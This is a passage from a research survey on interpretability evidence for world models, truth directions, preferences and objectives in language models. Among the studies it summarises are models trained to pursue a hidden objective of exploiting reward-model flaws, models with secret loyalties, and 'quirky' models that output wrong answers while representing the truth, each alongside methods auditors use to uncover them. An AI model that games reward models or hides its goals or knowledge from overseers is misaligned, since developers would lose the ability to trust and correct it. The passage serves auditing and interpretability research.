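The first two probes read the activations twice, once with each answer appended to the question. Contrast-consistent search, a method from Burns and colleagues, also reads both answers but hardly uses labels. It looks for a direction along which the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. It can learn from questions that nobody can answer, which in principle suits it to ELK, but it did much worse when its training data also included such questions. Varying the wording of the questions for one model cut the share of the gap that contrast-consistent search closed from 67% to about zero, while the best probe's share fell only from 87% to 83%.

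Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe's performance on familiar questions was close to its best, a rule that doesn't require any of Bob's answers. Results also varied by task, with the best probe closing 92% of the gap for judging whether reviews were positive but only 40% for science questions. An alarm may still be useful where probes fall short, since a detector fitted only to Alice's easy questions could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of about 0.95.

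These experiments separate what a model represents as true from what it outputs, at least for simple errors like these. They do not rule out a human simulator, because Alice is right even about the hard questions, so a probe that reads "what Alice would say" would score as well as one that reads the truth. One could check by adding Carol, who gets easy questions right but makes different mistakes from Bob on hard ones. A probe trained on Carol's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones could then return the truth, Bob's answer (what the model is about to output) or Carol's mistake (what the labeller would believe).

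Training also favored keeping track of the truth, because the models still had to answer correctly for Alice. The researchers made most of the models quirky using a light form of fine-tuning that restricts changes to the weights. When they adjusted all the weights instead, the best method closed 69% of the gap, compared with 76% for the same models under the lighter training.

Later work has turned to other kinds of hidden knowledge. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, although the word never appeared in the training data or the prompt. They recovered the word with interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders, but methods that did not use the model's internals were also effective. *Split Personality Training* proposes training a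 second persona inside the model to report what it knows, instead of using an external probe. Du and colleagues' test of a truth direction on new topics checks more directly whether truth probes generalise, and the direction did fairly well. But the test statements were simple and unambiguous, so the result provides little evidence about questions that the labellers themselves would get wrong.

### What survives post-training

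Developers first train a language model on large amounts of text. This stage is called *pre-training*, and it produces a *base model*. In *post-training*, they teach the model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and so on. One simple hypothesis is that pre-training produces a world model and post-training adds a policy on top. Du and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of several models to find out what post-training changes.

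The researchers first looked for where the models store facts. They gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and copied in activations from the true statement about Paris, one layer and one word at a time. Where the copy moved the model's answer from FALSE towards TRUE, they inferred that the activations carried the relevant knowledge. The activations that mattered were at the city, the country and the last word of the prompt. In the Llama models, the maps of these locations before and after post-training correlated at about 0.98 or higher, but the comparison is coarse because the researchers sorted the effects into steps and set everything in the lower half of the range to zero. Some similarity is also expected, because any model that judges such sentences has to use the city and the country.

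Activations copied from the base model into the post-trained one nearly always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training had apparently kept the old representations of facts and added new ones that the base model couldn't use.

Post-training hardly changed the truth direction. A probe fitted to the base Llama model scored within four percentage points of the post-trained model's probe on every topic, and the base model's direction worked about as well for steering as the post-trained model's.

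Refusal was different. Arditi and colleagues had already found a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request. Du and colleagues computed this direction in three versions of Llama and tested each one on the fully post-trained model, removing it for harmful requests and adding it for harmless ones.

| Direction used | Harmful requests refused, direction removed | Harmless requests refused, direction added |
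|---|---|---|
| none | 98% | 0% |
| from the fully post-trained model | 1% | 100% |
| from a model after the first stage of post-training | 36% | 98% |
| from the base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the finished model, but adding it to the partly post-trained model made that model refuse 85% of harmless requests. The base model already refused 21% of harmful requests. Post-training seems to have rebuilt a behaviour that the base model had in a weak form.

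So the representations of facts mostly survived post-training and the mechanism for refusing did not, as one would expect if post-training mainly changed the policy. But this doesn't show that the representations are separate from the policy. Post-training starts from the base model's weights, and little in it would change how the model represents Paris, whether or not those weights also affect the model's behavior. Removing the refusal direction and checking whether the truth probe still works would be more informative, and would again apply Harding's condition. The base model also contains more than a world model, because it has learned to write what people write, including refusals.

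There is also evidence that post-training affects how a model interprets a situation. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, decoded concepts that Anthropic's Claude models could mention. After post-training, reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appeared while the model was still reading the user's message. The base model showed much less of this "point of view". If a model's description of the user's situation already includes the assistant's reaction to it, removing the policy will not leave a neutral description.

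### Whether a fact is available everywhere

A probe can find a fact that only some of the model's behaviour depends on. For example, the Eiffel Tower edit that Ruthenis discussed changed the model's answers about the tower but not about Rome. One explanation comes from earlier research, summarised by Du and colleagues, that treats some of a transformer's layers as memories that store values under keys. On this view, editing the value stored under "Eiffel Tower" changes what the model retrieves for that key but not for "Rome".

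An edit to the weights may fail to spread for reasons that have little to do with how the model normally learns. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* by letting models learn something new from the prompt. They assigned ordinary, unrelated words to the squares of a grid and gave the model a long random walk, written as a sequence of words in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. As the walk went on, the activations for the words came to resemble the grid, with neighbouring words close together and distant words far apart.

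The models then had to use the grid. In one task, they received about ten examples of a rule, such as "go two squares down", and had to apply it to a new word. Suppose "wing" is two squares below "city". The two words never occur next to each other in the walk, so a model that only remembers which words followed which cannot get from one to the other. The four open models tested did badly, scoring at most about 40%, on the four-by-four grid. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt gave each word's coordinates, so they could often work out the rule when they had the map in writing. Frontier reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning, did better but were still unreliable.

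A simpler task gave a similar result. Models predicted a valid next step when they had to continue the walk immediately, but struggled when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before their answer. The grid was represented just as well in both cases. Lepori and colleagues call a representation *inert* if it can be read from the activations but plays no causal part in the response. By this report's definitions, the models had a state representation of the grid, and anyone relying on a probe would have overestimated what the models could do with it. The researchers also found that the grid was less faithfully represented in the words of the rule examples than in the walk. The representation may therefore have degraded by the time the models needed it, in addition to going unused.

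### A workspace that some tasks share

Gurnee and colleagues found much better evidence of shared representations. Their method assigns a direction to each word in the model's vocabulary, based on how activations at a middle layer affect what the model will say. For each layer they compute

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer,

where *h_layer* stands for the activations at that layer and *h_final* for those at the last layer, at the same word or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in the first alters the second, and the average covers a thousand prompts. Combining *J* with the step that turns the final activations into word scores gives each word's direction. A concept that is strongly active along one of these directions is one that the model could readily put into words, even if it never does.

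To test whether different tasks use the same representation of a concept, the researchers swapped the strengths of two directions, such as "France" and "China", and left the rest of the activations unchanged. They made the same swap in prompts about France's capital, main language and continent, and all the answers changed to the correct ones for China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the correct new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. The models may calculate with small numbers in some other format, or the directions for number words may be the wrong ones to edit.

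The model also uses the shared concepts in reasoning. When it is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" becomes active although the word never appears. Swapping it with the direction for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps succeeded in 70% of two-step questions on Claude Sonnet 4.5. To check that these directions were special, the researchers found each hidden concept by a different method and divided its representation into the part along the word directions and the rest. The first part made up only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the rest. When they swapped the rest and also held the first part fixed, the answer changed in 6% of trials.

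Gurnee and colleagues compare this small set of representations to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose, a store that many processes in the brain can read. The set never accounted for more than a tenth of the variance in the activations, and much of the model's behaviour doesn't depend on it. Given a passage in Spanish, the model named a Spanish-language author when asked for one. After the researchers swapped the representations of "Spanish" and "French", it named Victor Hugo instead, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. They made the swap only at the words of the question, so the model might have taken the language directly from the passage. A second experiment avoids this problem. To continue a text with lines of roughly equal length, a model has to keep track of how many characters each line has. The researchers changed counts in the forties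 to counts in the sixties at every position. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered 65 instead of 46, but it still broke its lines in the same place.

Ruthenis expected all parts of a capable system to look things up in one world model. The model uses the workspace this way for questions and multi-step reasoning, but not for line breaks. Someone who extracted only the workspace would therefore miss the counts the model uses for routine writing. They would also extract plans, which are held in the same format as the description of the world. When the model writes a couplet, the planned rhyme is active before the second line begins, and changing it from "fight" to "light" alters the words that lead up to it.

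These results are consistent with the failed fact edits and the inert grids. Editing the weights for "Eiffel Tower" changes one route by which a fact can enter the workspace, whereas swapping "France" for "China" changes the workspace's contents directly. The grid results come from different and mostly smaller models. A word's position on an arbitrary grid also has no name of its own, so the method that found the workspace could easily miss it.

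### When a representation counts as a belief

Researchers often describe such findings in terms of what a model "believes". Economists measure people's beliefs by offering them bets, but this is hard to do with a language model, which cannot collect winnings and may not want them. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose looking inside the model for a mechanism that labels sentences as true or false, with labels that help determine the model's output. They reject the argument that a system built to predict words cannot have beliefs, because tracking the truth may help it predict well. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproducing, and they still came to track the truth in some areas.

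This is a stricter standard than Yetman's conditions for a representation, which require that a state carry information the system can exploit, that exploiting it enable robust behaviour, and that the state help cause that behaviour. The workspace's "Spanish" plausibly meets those conditions without representing anything as true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four criteria for a belief, which a representation can meet to varying degrees. The truth direction in the base Llama model has mixed results on these criteria.

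| Criterion | What it asks | The truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy | Does it match the facts where the model could know them? | 77–97% on new topics |
| coherence | Do the scores of related claims fit together, such as a claim and its negation? | unknown from the accuracy figures |
| uniformity | Does the same readout work across subjects? | largely, though less well for miscellaneous facts |
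| use | Does the model rely on it in deciding what to output? | yes for TRUE or FALSE answers, unknown for other tasks |

The last row matters most for separating a world model from a policy. If the direction encodes a belief that Paris is in France, reversing it should change more than whether the model answers TRUE. The model should also give different travel directions and recommend different phrasebooks. If only the verdict changes, the direction is part of the mechanism for answering true-or-false questions.

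Checking how the predictor uses a representation can also help in the diamond example. To predict the footage from a later moment when a guard opens the case, the predictor must represent the diamond's real location, but it may not have to represent what a viewer would believe. So if the reporter is a direct translator, editing the representation that supposedly records the theft should change the predicted footage. A language model is a harder case because it learned from people's writing, and what people believe helps predict what they write. Representing the truth and representing common opinion are both useful for its predictions, so a probe trained on human labels could find either.

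## Language models: expected success, preferences and objectives

Researchers have also found activations in language models that they say encode *value*, but they use the word for three different things. Suppose the hospital robot is carrying a parcel to the pharmacy. Its estimate that it has an 80% chance of arriving by noon is a *forecast*. If it consistently chooses a delivery to the pharmacy over one to the kitchen when its engineers ask, it has a *preference*. If it recharges early, waits for lifts and finds ways around locked doors so that the medicines reach the patients, it is pursuing an *objective*, which it does without anyone offering it a choice.

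Expected success, preferences and objectives do not imply one another. The robot may make an accurate forecast without using it to choose its actions, and its consistent answers about deliveries may have no effect on where it drives. Evidence for one is therefore weak evidence for the other two.

### Neurons that predict a right answer

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for forecasts in models that solve problems step by step. They define the value of a partly written answer as

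V(sₜ) = E[r | sₜ],

where *sₜ* is the question plus the text written so far, and the reward *r* is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The value is therefore the probability that the model will get the answer right if it carries on.

They trained a probe with one hidden layer to estimate this value from a single layer's activations, using *temporal-difference learning*. This method compares each estimate with the next one, and the last estimate with the actual result. Suppose the probe estimates 0.4 after the question and 0.7 after the model's first step, and the answer is right. The errors are then 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 and 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The full formula also multiplies later estimates by a discount, which is almost exactly 1 here. Training reduces the sum of the squared errors over many answers.

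Xu and colleagues then ranked the probe's inputs by the total size of their outgoing weights and removed all but the top few. The probe predicted success about as well with less than 1% of its inputs as with all of them. The researchers call the remaining inputs *value neurons*, although each is one coordinate of the running total that a transformer's layers share, not a unit inside a layer.

Before the model starts its answer, the value neurons predict only modestly well whether it will be right. On four models and two sets of problems, they ranked a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong 67% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. A linear probe on all the activations scored 60%, and asking the model how confident it was scored 52%. But the length of the question alone scored 62%, and for the smallest model it beat the value neurons on both sets.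 The 67% also uses whichever degree of pruning worked best. At the end of the answer, when the model's reasoning is available to the probe, the score was mostly above 80%.

Xu and colleagues also looked for *dopamine neurons*, named after brain cells that signal when a reward is better or worse than expected. They had the model complete an answer several times from the end of each paragraph. If 30% of the completions were right before a paragraph and 80% after it, that paragraph had raised the expected reward by 0.5. A second probe learned to predict these changes, again from a small set of neurons. Its predictions correlated only loosely with the actual changes (0.28, averaged over the layers of one model), but they were useful for choosing between paragraphs. When a program generated four versions of each paragraph and kept the one that the probe scored highest, three models solved an average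 of 72.3% of the problems in MATH500, a set of maths questions, compared with 66.1% when the program chose at random and 67.3% with the best alternative method.

### Removing the value neurons

To test whether the model's performance depends on the value neurons, the researchers set the top 1% of them to zero in one layer of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. They then compared the drop in performance with the drop from removing the same number of other neurons. The unedited model solved 75.2% of MATH500.

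| Neurons removed | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| value neurons | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% |
| random neurons | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| neurons picked by a probe for the next word | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.2% |
| neurons with the largest weights | 74.6% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| neurons picked by Wanda, a pruning method | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% |

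Four other controls removed coordinates that earlier research had identified as unusually large or influential. In layer 2, the most damaging of these controls lowered the score to 65.8%.

The damage also depended on the task. Removing the value neurons in layer 2 lowered accuracy by 40.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and by 16.0 points on the science questions in ARC. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 points on another.

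Xu and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary. A probe trained on a different sample of the model's answers might select different neurons. The selected neurons may also overlap with coordinates that have large activations, where any edit does more harm, and the extra controls only partly address this concern. The researchers credit an independent replication by Nell Watson with improving their understanding of the results.

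The removals show that the value neurons matter for solving problems, but they may matter for some reason other than the forecast, and better controls of this kind would not rule that out. Neurons that encode the type of problem, for example, would help a probe predict success and also help the model find the method. Removing them would ruin the model's maths even if the model had never used an estimate of its own success. The contrast with factual recall doesn't rule this out either. Reasoning answers are usually longer than a name or a date, so an edit that does a little harm at each word has more chances to make them go wrong.

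An edit that raised or lowered the forecast would be more informative. If the model uses the forecast, lowering it halfway through a sound solution should make the model recheck its work or try another method, and raising it during a flawed solution should make the model continue. Xu and colleagues suggest steering these neurons as a next step.

### Whether a forecast belongs to the world model

An estimate of success is correct or incorrect depending on what happens, like a robot's estimate of how long a lift will take. A model can make such an estimate without wanting to succeed. If an examiner had rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones, the expected reward would be 1 − V instead of V, and the same neurons would predict it just as well. A probe for expected reward therefore can't show which result the model favours, if it favours either.

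So the forecast is best counted as part of the world model, although it also describes the language model's own policy, since it estimates how likely that policy is to reach the right answer. If engineers kept the hospital robot's map but gave it a better route planner, its estimates of corridor lengths would still be right, but its estimated chance of arriving by noon would be too low. Xu and colleagues likewise expect their probes to need updating when a model's policy changes substantially. Anyone who extracted a world model to use with a new policy would have to discard or retrain such forecasts.

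Some of the information does survive further training. The researchers compared the top 1% of value neurons in the base model with the top 1% in each of two versions trained by reinforcement learning. The neurons common to both sets made up 28% and 29% of all those in either set, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. Before reinforcement learning, the base model had apparently learned something about which problems it would solve.

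A forecast becomes a value-like component if the system acts to raise it. In the search over paragraphs, the researchers' program, not the model, chose the option with the highest expected improvement. It is still unknown whether the model makes similar choices by itself.

### Fitting a ranking to forced choices

Preferences require a comparison between outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer, allowing only A or B as an answer. The researchers asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, then looked for a set of *utilities*, one for each outcome, that would explain the choices.

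Their method treats the utility of an outcome as a random quantity with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If one outcome has a mean of 1, the other a mean of 0, and each a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time. A good fit means that one noisy ranking accounts for most of the choices.

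The fit improved with model size. The largest models had cyclic preferences (*x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*) in fewer than 1% of triples. When they answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. Some rankings were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

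Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the fitted utilities from a model's activations. In larger models, the probes' predictions accounted for the model's choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The researchers take this as evidence that the models represent utility internally. But each outcome has a fixed text and a fixed utility, so a probe could do well using only information about the text's subject.

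### How stable the rankings are

The most direct criticism concerns the forced choice. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeats the comparison between countries but has GPT-4o rate its preference on a scale. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model favoured some countries over others, much as before. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose "no preference" for 100% of the pairs.

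The neutral answer may not be the more sincere one, since post-training teaches models to say that all lives are equal. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model might deny a bias when asked outright. But the result shows that the ranking depends on a format that makes the model choose between the options. Rewording alone can also have large effects. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 82 models facing a group vote chose one option in 4.3% of trials under one description and 68.8% under a logically equivalent one.

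In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether the rankings extend to new cases. They took an outcome from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of it, giving a ladder of seven rungs. They compared every rung with the same 30 unrelated outcomes. A model should choose a better version of an outcome over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a worse version, and a ladder passes a comparison only if this holds for every pair of rungs.

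On average, the models passed 59.5% of the comparisons, but when they saw two rungs side by side, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. Letting a model reason before answering usually improved its results, while larger models did not reliably do better.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
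| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The test is strict, because a single small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. On average, the win rates fitted a steadily rising or falling curve well, so the models were clearly responding to how good the outcome was. Noise in the ranking would cause some dips by chance where neighbouring rungs are nearly equal. Noise probably doesn't explain all the failures, though, because they were much more common for outcomes about religion and personal freedom than for outcomes about saving lives. The safest reading is that these models have rough preferences that a utility function summarises better in some areas than in others.

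In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result by making 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models had stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of task, and these preferences were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. This conflicts with Ajayi and colleagues' finding about size, but a disposition to pick maths over relationship advice is easier to keep consistent than a ranking of policies on religion.

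### A preference vector that changes with the character

The best evidence for an internal representation of preference comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues' *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026). They had two language models choose which task to complete from each of a series of pairs, and fitted utilities to the choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the model's activations at the end of the task description, and called the probe's direction the *preference vector*.

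In Gemma-3-27B, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities of new tasks at 0.87, and at 0.83 when the probe's training data excluded the task's whole topic. To check whether the probe was only detecting subject matter, the researchers trained a second probe on a separate network that encodes the content of texts. The second probe predicted the utilities less well.

A more demanding test changed the model's preferences but kept the tasks the same. Normally, the preference vector scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than harmless ones on the same topics. When a prompt told the model to play an evil character, the vector scored the harmful tasks 1.15 points higher. The probe on the text encoder still scored them lower, but the gap shrank from 3.23 points to 1.01. The content of the conversation therefore does not easily explain the preference vector's response to the change of character.

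The vector also affects choices. The researchers added it to the activations for one task's words and subtracted it from those for the other's. As the edit went from strongly negative to strongly positive, Gemma's probability of choosing the first task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. No comparable result exists for the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues probed, and the cheese channels in the maze network gave less control over the mouse's behavior.

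The preference vector distinguishes true statements from false ones, although its training data consisted of choices between tasks. This complicates any attempt to separate the vector from the rest of the model. The model may prefer saying true things, or the vector may overlap with the truth directions that other probes find. Removing the preference vector and then testing a truth probe would show how far the two depend on each other, as Harding's condition requires.

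The second finding is that the vector also steered choices under six other characters, though it came from the model's default character, a helpful assistant. It partly predicted the evil character's utilities, with a correlation of 0.24, even though those utilities correlated negatively with the assistant's. Pushing along the vector in open-ended conversation seemed to make the evil character more evil. The characters therefore share part of a mechanism for marking things as good, but what it marks depends on which character is active. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying all the characters.

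Extracting this vector would reveal the scale on which the model scores tasks, but not the scores themselves. Those would have to come from whatever represents the current character, and that representation may also shape how the model describes a situation.

### When a preference does not motivate

A vector that controls choices between two tasks might still have little influence when nobody asks for a choice. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether fitted utilities act as incentives. They fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then had each model write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Other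 language models judged pairs of entries without being shown the outcomes.

| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| high-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| urged to do well against not urged | 76.8% |
| told "world-class" against told "skilled" | 61.2% |
| harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could detect the difference. The last row also shows that the models took into account what the sponsor would fund, because they wrote worse when it was something post-training had probably taught them to avoid.

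The result may have explanations other than a lack of motivation. The models may not have believed the sponsor was real, or may already have been writing as well as they could without an incentive. The high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes were also often both good, such as saving lives in two different countries. But a person who cared ten times as much about one country as another would probably try at least a little harder for it, so the result counts against treating the exchange rates as objectives.

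Differences in effort may show up in how long a model persists instead of in the quality of its work. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persist in a task leading to a donation depends on who will receive the donation. If this result holds up, preferences sometimes do affect behaviour without a forced choice, and the remaining question is which preferences do so and under what conditions.

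### A hidden objective and the knowledge behind it

Researchers studying a preference have to ask whether it guides anything else, but they can study an objective by training it into a model and seeing whether others can find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their experiment involved *reward models*, networks that developers train to predict how highly people will rate an answer and then use to train a language model. A flawed reward model gives high scores to answers that exploit its flaw.

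The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about such flaws. One supposed flaw was giving recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws, and it went on to exploit others that it had only read about. This is the main evidence that it had learned an objective, because separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, would not have covered flaws left out of the second stage of training.

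Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model, without access to its weights or training data, and did not find the objective.

Suppose a team finds a feature that is active both on documents about the chocolate flaw and when the model writes a recipe. The feature might encode knowledge of the flaw, which belongs to the world model, or the aim of exploiting flaws. Its activity doesn't show which, because exploiting a flaw requires knowledge of it, so that knowledge should also be active in both places. The model might stop adding chocolate when the feature is removed, but it would also stop if it had lost its knowledge of the flaw. The researchers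 would also need to ask it about the flaw after removing the feature.

| What the feature encodes | After removal, can the model describe the chocolate flaw? | Does it still add chocolate? | Does it still exploit other flaws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| knowledge of the chocolate flaw | no | no | yes |
| the aim of exploiting flaws | yes | no | no |
| a habit of adding chocolate | yes | no | yes |

A second test would change only the model's knowledge. After training on new documents stating that reward models now penalise chocolate, a model that aims for high scores should leave chocolate out, while one that adds it out of habit should keep doing so. It would also help to compare the model with one that had been trained on the documents describing the flaws but had not yet learned to exploit them, because a feature equally active in both would probably encode knowledge.

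The two-stage training may have made the objective easier to find, because it gave the model explicit knowledge of what it was exploiting. *AuditBench* (2026) offers some support for this. It presents 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and an AI agent that audits them using different sets of tools. Models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations. The agent did best with tools that only query the model, although tools that examine its internals sometimes helped. A model that learned an objective from rewards alone might never represent it in words, so auditors looking for features about reward models might find none.

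## Recovering a world model or a goal from behaviour alone

The auditing agent that searched 56 language models for hidden behaviours did best with tools that only queried the models. Outside auditors may have no other option, because companies often keep a model's weights private. Two theoretical results seem to conflict on how much auditors could learn about an agent's world model or goals from its behaviour alone. One is a proof that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent reveal how its environment works, and the other is a proof that even a complete record of an agent's choices doesn't reveal its goals.

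### Agents that accept many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that agents that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have an internal model of the world. For such agents, this contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model because the world is its own best model.

Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with a fixed probability *P*, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent always knows which state it is in. They use "world model" to mean a transition model that estimates each of these probabilities, so a state representation alone would not count.

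The simplest goals require a state or an action to occur now, at the next step or eventually. These goals can form a sequence, whose length is its *depth*, and "or" can join several sequences into one goal. For example, the hospital robot might have to eventually reach the pharmacy and then ring the bell at the next step, or find a nurse.

An agent here is a policy that receives a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Its performance guarantee covers goals up to a *maximum goal depth*, n. The *failure rate*, δ, limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent on those goals. If the best agent would achieve some goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 must achieve it with probability at least 0.6. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's architecture or training.

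### Either-or goals

Suppose the engineers want to know how often the lift opens when the robot presses the button. They give the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can beep, then press the button on ten separate visits and have the lift open at most *k* times. Or it can flash its light, then press the button on ten separate visits and have the lift open more than *k* times. The first action commits the robot to one option, so a good robot chooses the more likely one. If the lift opens with probability 0.7, the odds are as follows.

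| k | Lift opens at most k times | Lift opens more than k times | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | flash |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | flash |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | beep |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | beep |

A perfect robot switches from flashing to beeping when the engineers raise *k* to 7, so the procedure estimates the probability as (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65. The engineers need only the first action for each goal, so the robot never has to press the button.

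The estimate is less precise if the robot is imperfect. With a failure rate of 0.5, the robot may choose any option at least half as likely as the other, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.75.

Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole transition model. A building with 100 states and 4 actions has 40,000 combinations. Richens and colleagues suggest finding the switch by binary search, which would take about four goals per combination, or about 160,000 in all.

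### How accurate the recovered model is

Each attempt adds two steps to the goal (getting to the lift and pressing the button, then the outcome), and the first action adds one, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. For an agent with maximum goal depth n and failure rate δ, the theorem says that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with P = 0.5, this gives:

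| Maximum goal depth | Failure rate | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.14 |

Depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that fails 90% of the time by this measure would still reveal the probability to within 0.05 if the guarantee held to a depth of about 2,000. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. For P = 0.01, the estimate from a perfect agent at depth 50 could be off by 0.02, twice the probability itself. A capable agent may therefore know little about unlikely events, such as a fire in the west corridor.

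Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For each amount of random experience, they trained ten agents and averaged the errors in the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of experience | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
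| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The recovered models were fairly accurate on average, even though all the agents failed completely at some goals and the theorem therefore guaranteed nothing about them. But these agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to work out which option was likelier. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model the agent already has. It doesn't show that a network trained without one, like the Sokoban network, would be good enough at such goals for the procedure to work. Goals deeper than 50 hardly helped, probably because most of the remaining error was in the agents' own models.

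### Which agents the theorem covers

If an agent's goals concern only the next step, we can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from its choices. A robot told to be in the ward at the next step goes left if the left door leads there with probability 0.9 and the right door with probability 0.8, but it would also go left if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect agent with such goals are compatible with any value of any transition probability, because the same choices would also be optimal in a building where every action had the same effect. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes could therefore rely entirely on heuristics such as "left for the ward".

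At the other extreme, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that an imperfect agent cannot keep to any failure rate below 1 as goals get deeper without limit, at least if it is deterministic and chooses each action from the current state and goal alone. They expect real agents to know some parts of their environment well and others badly, so they test one transition at a time. For transitions that pass, they prove a tighter bound:

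|P̂ − P| ≤ 1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

In one of their experiments, at n = 100, it was 0.67%, compared with 5.31% for the original bound. In a maze with 625 squares, their agent fetched a key and opened a door almost optimally when both were at transitions that had passed. When the researchers put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, the agent often got stuck in loops. However, deciding which transitions pass requires the true probability or a good estimate of it, so the test can audit what an agent knows about a familiar environment but can't be used to learn about an unfamiliar one.

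*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that can't observe the state. For agents that choose at random, the theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because a robot that tossed a coin to choose between beeping and flashing would always do at least half as well as the best robot, yet its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker than for a deterministic agent. For P = 0.5, 50 attempts and a failure rate of 0.4, the error could be 0.18 instead of 0.09.

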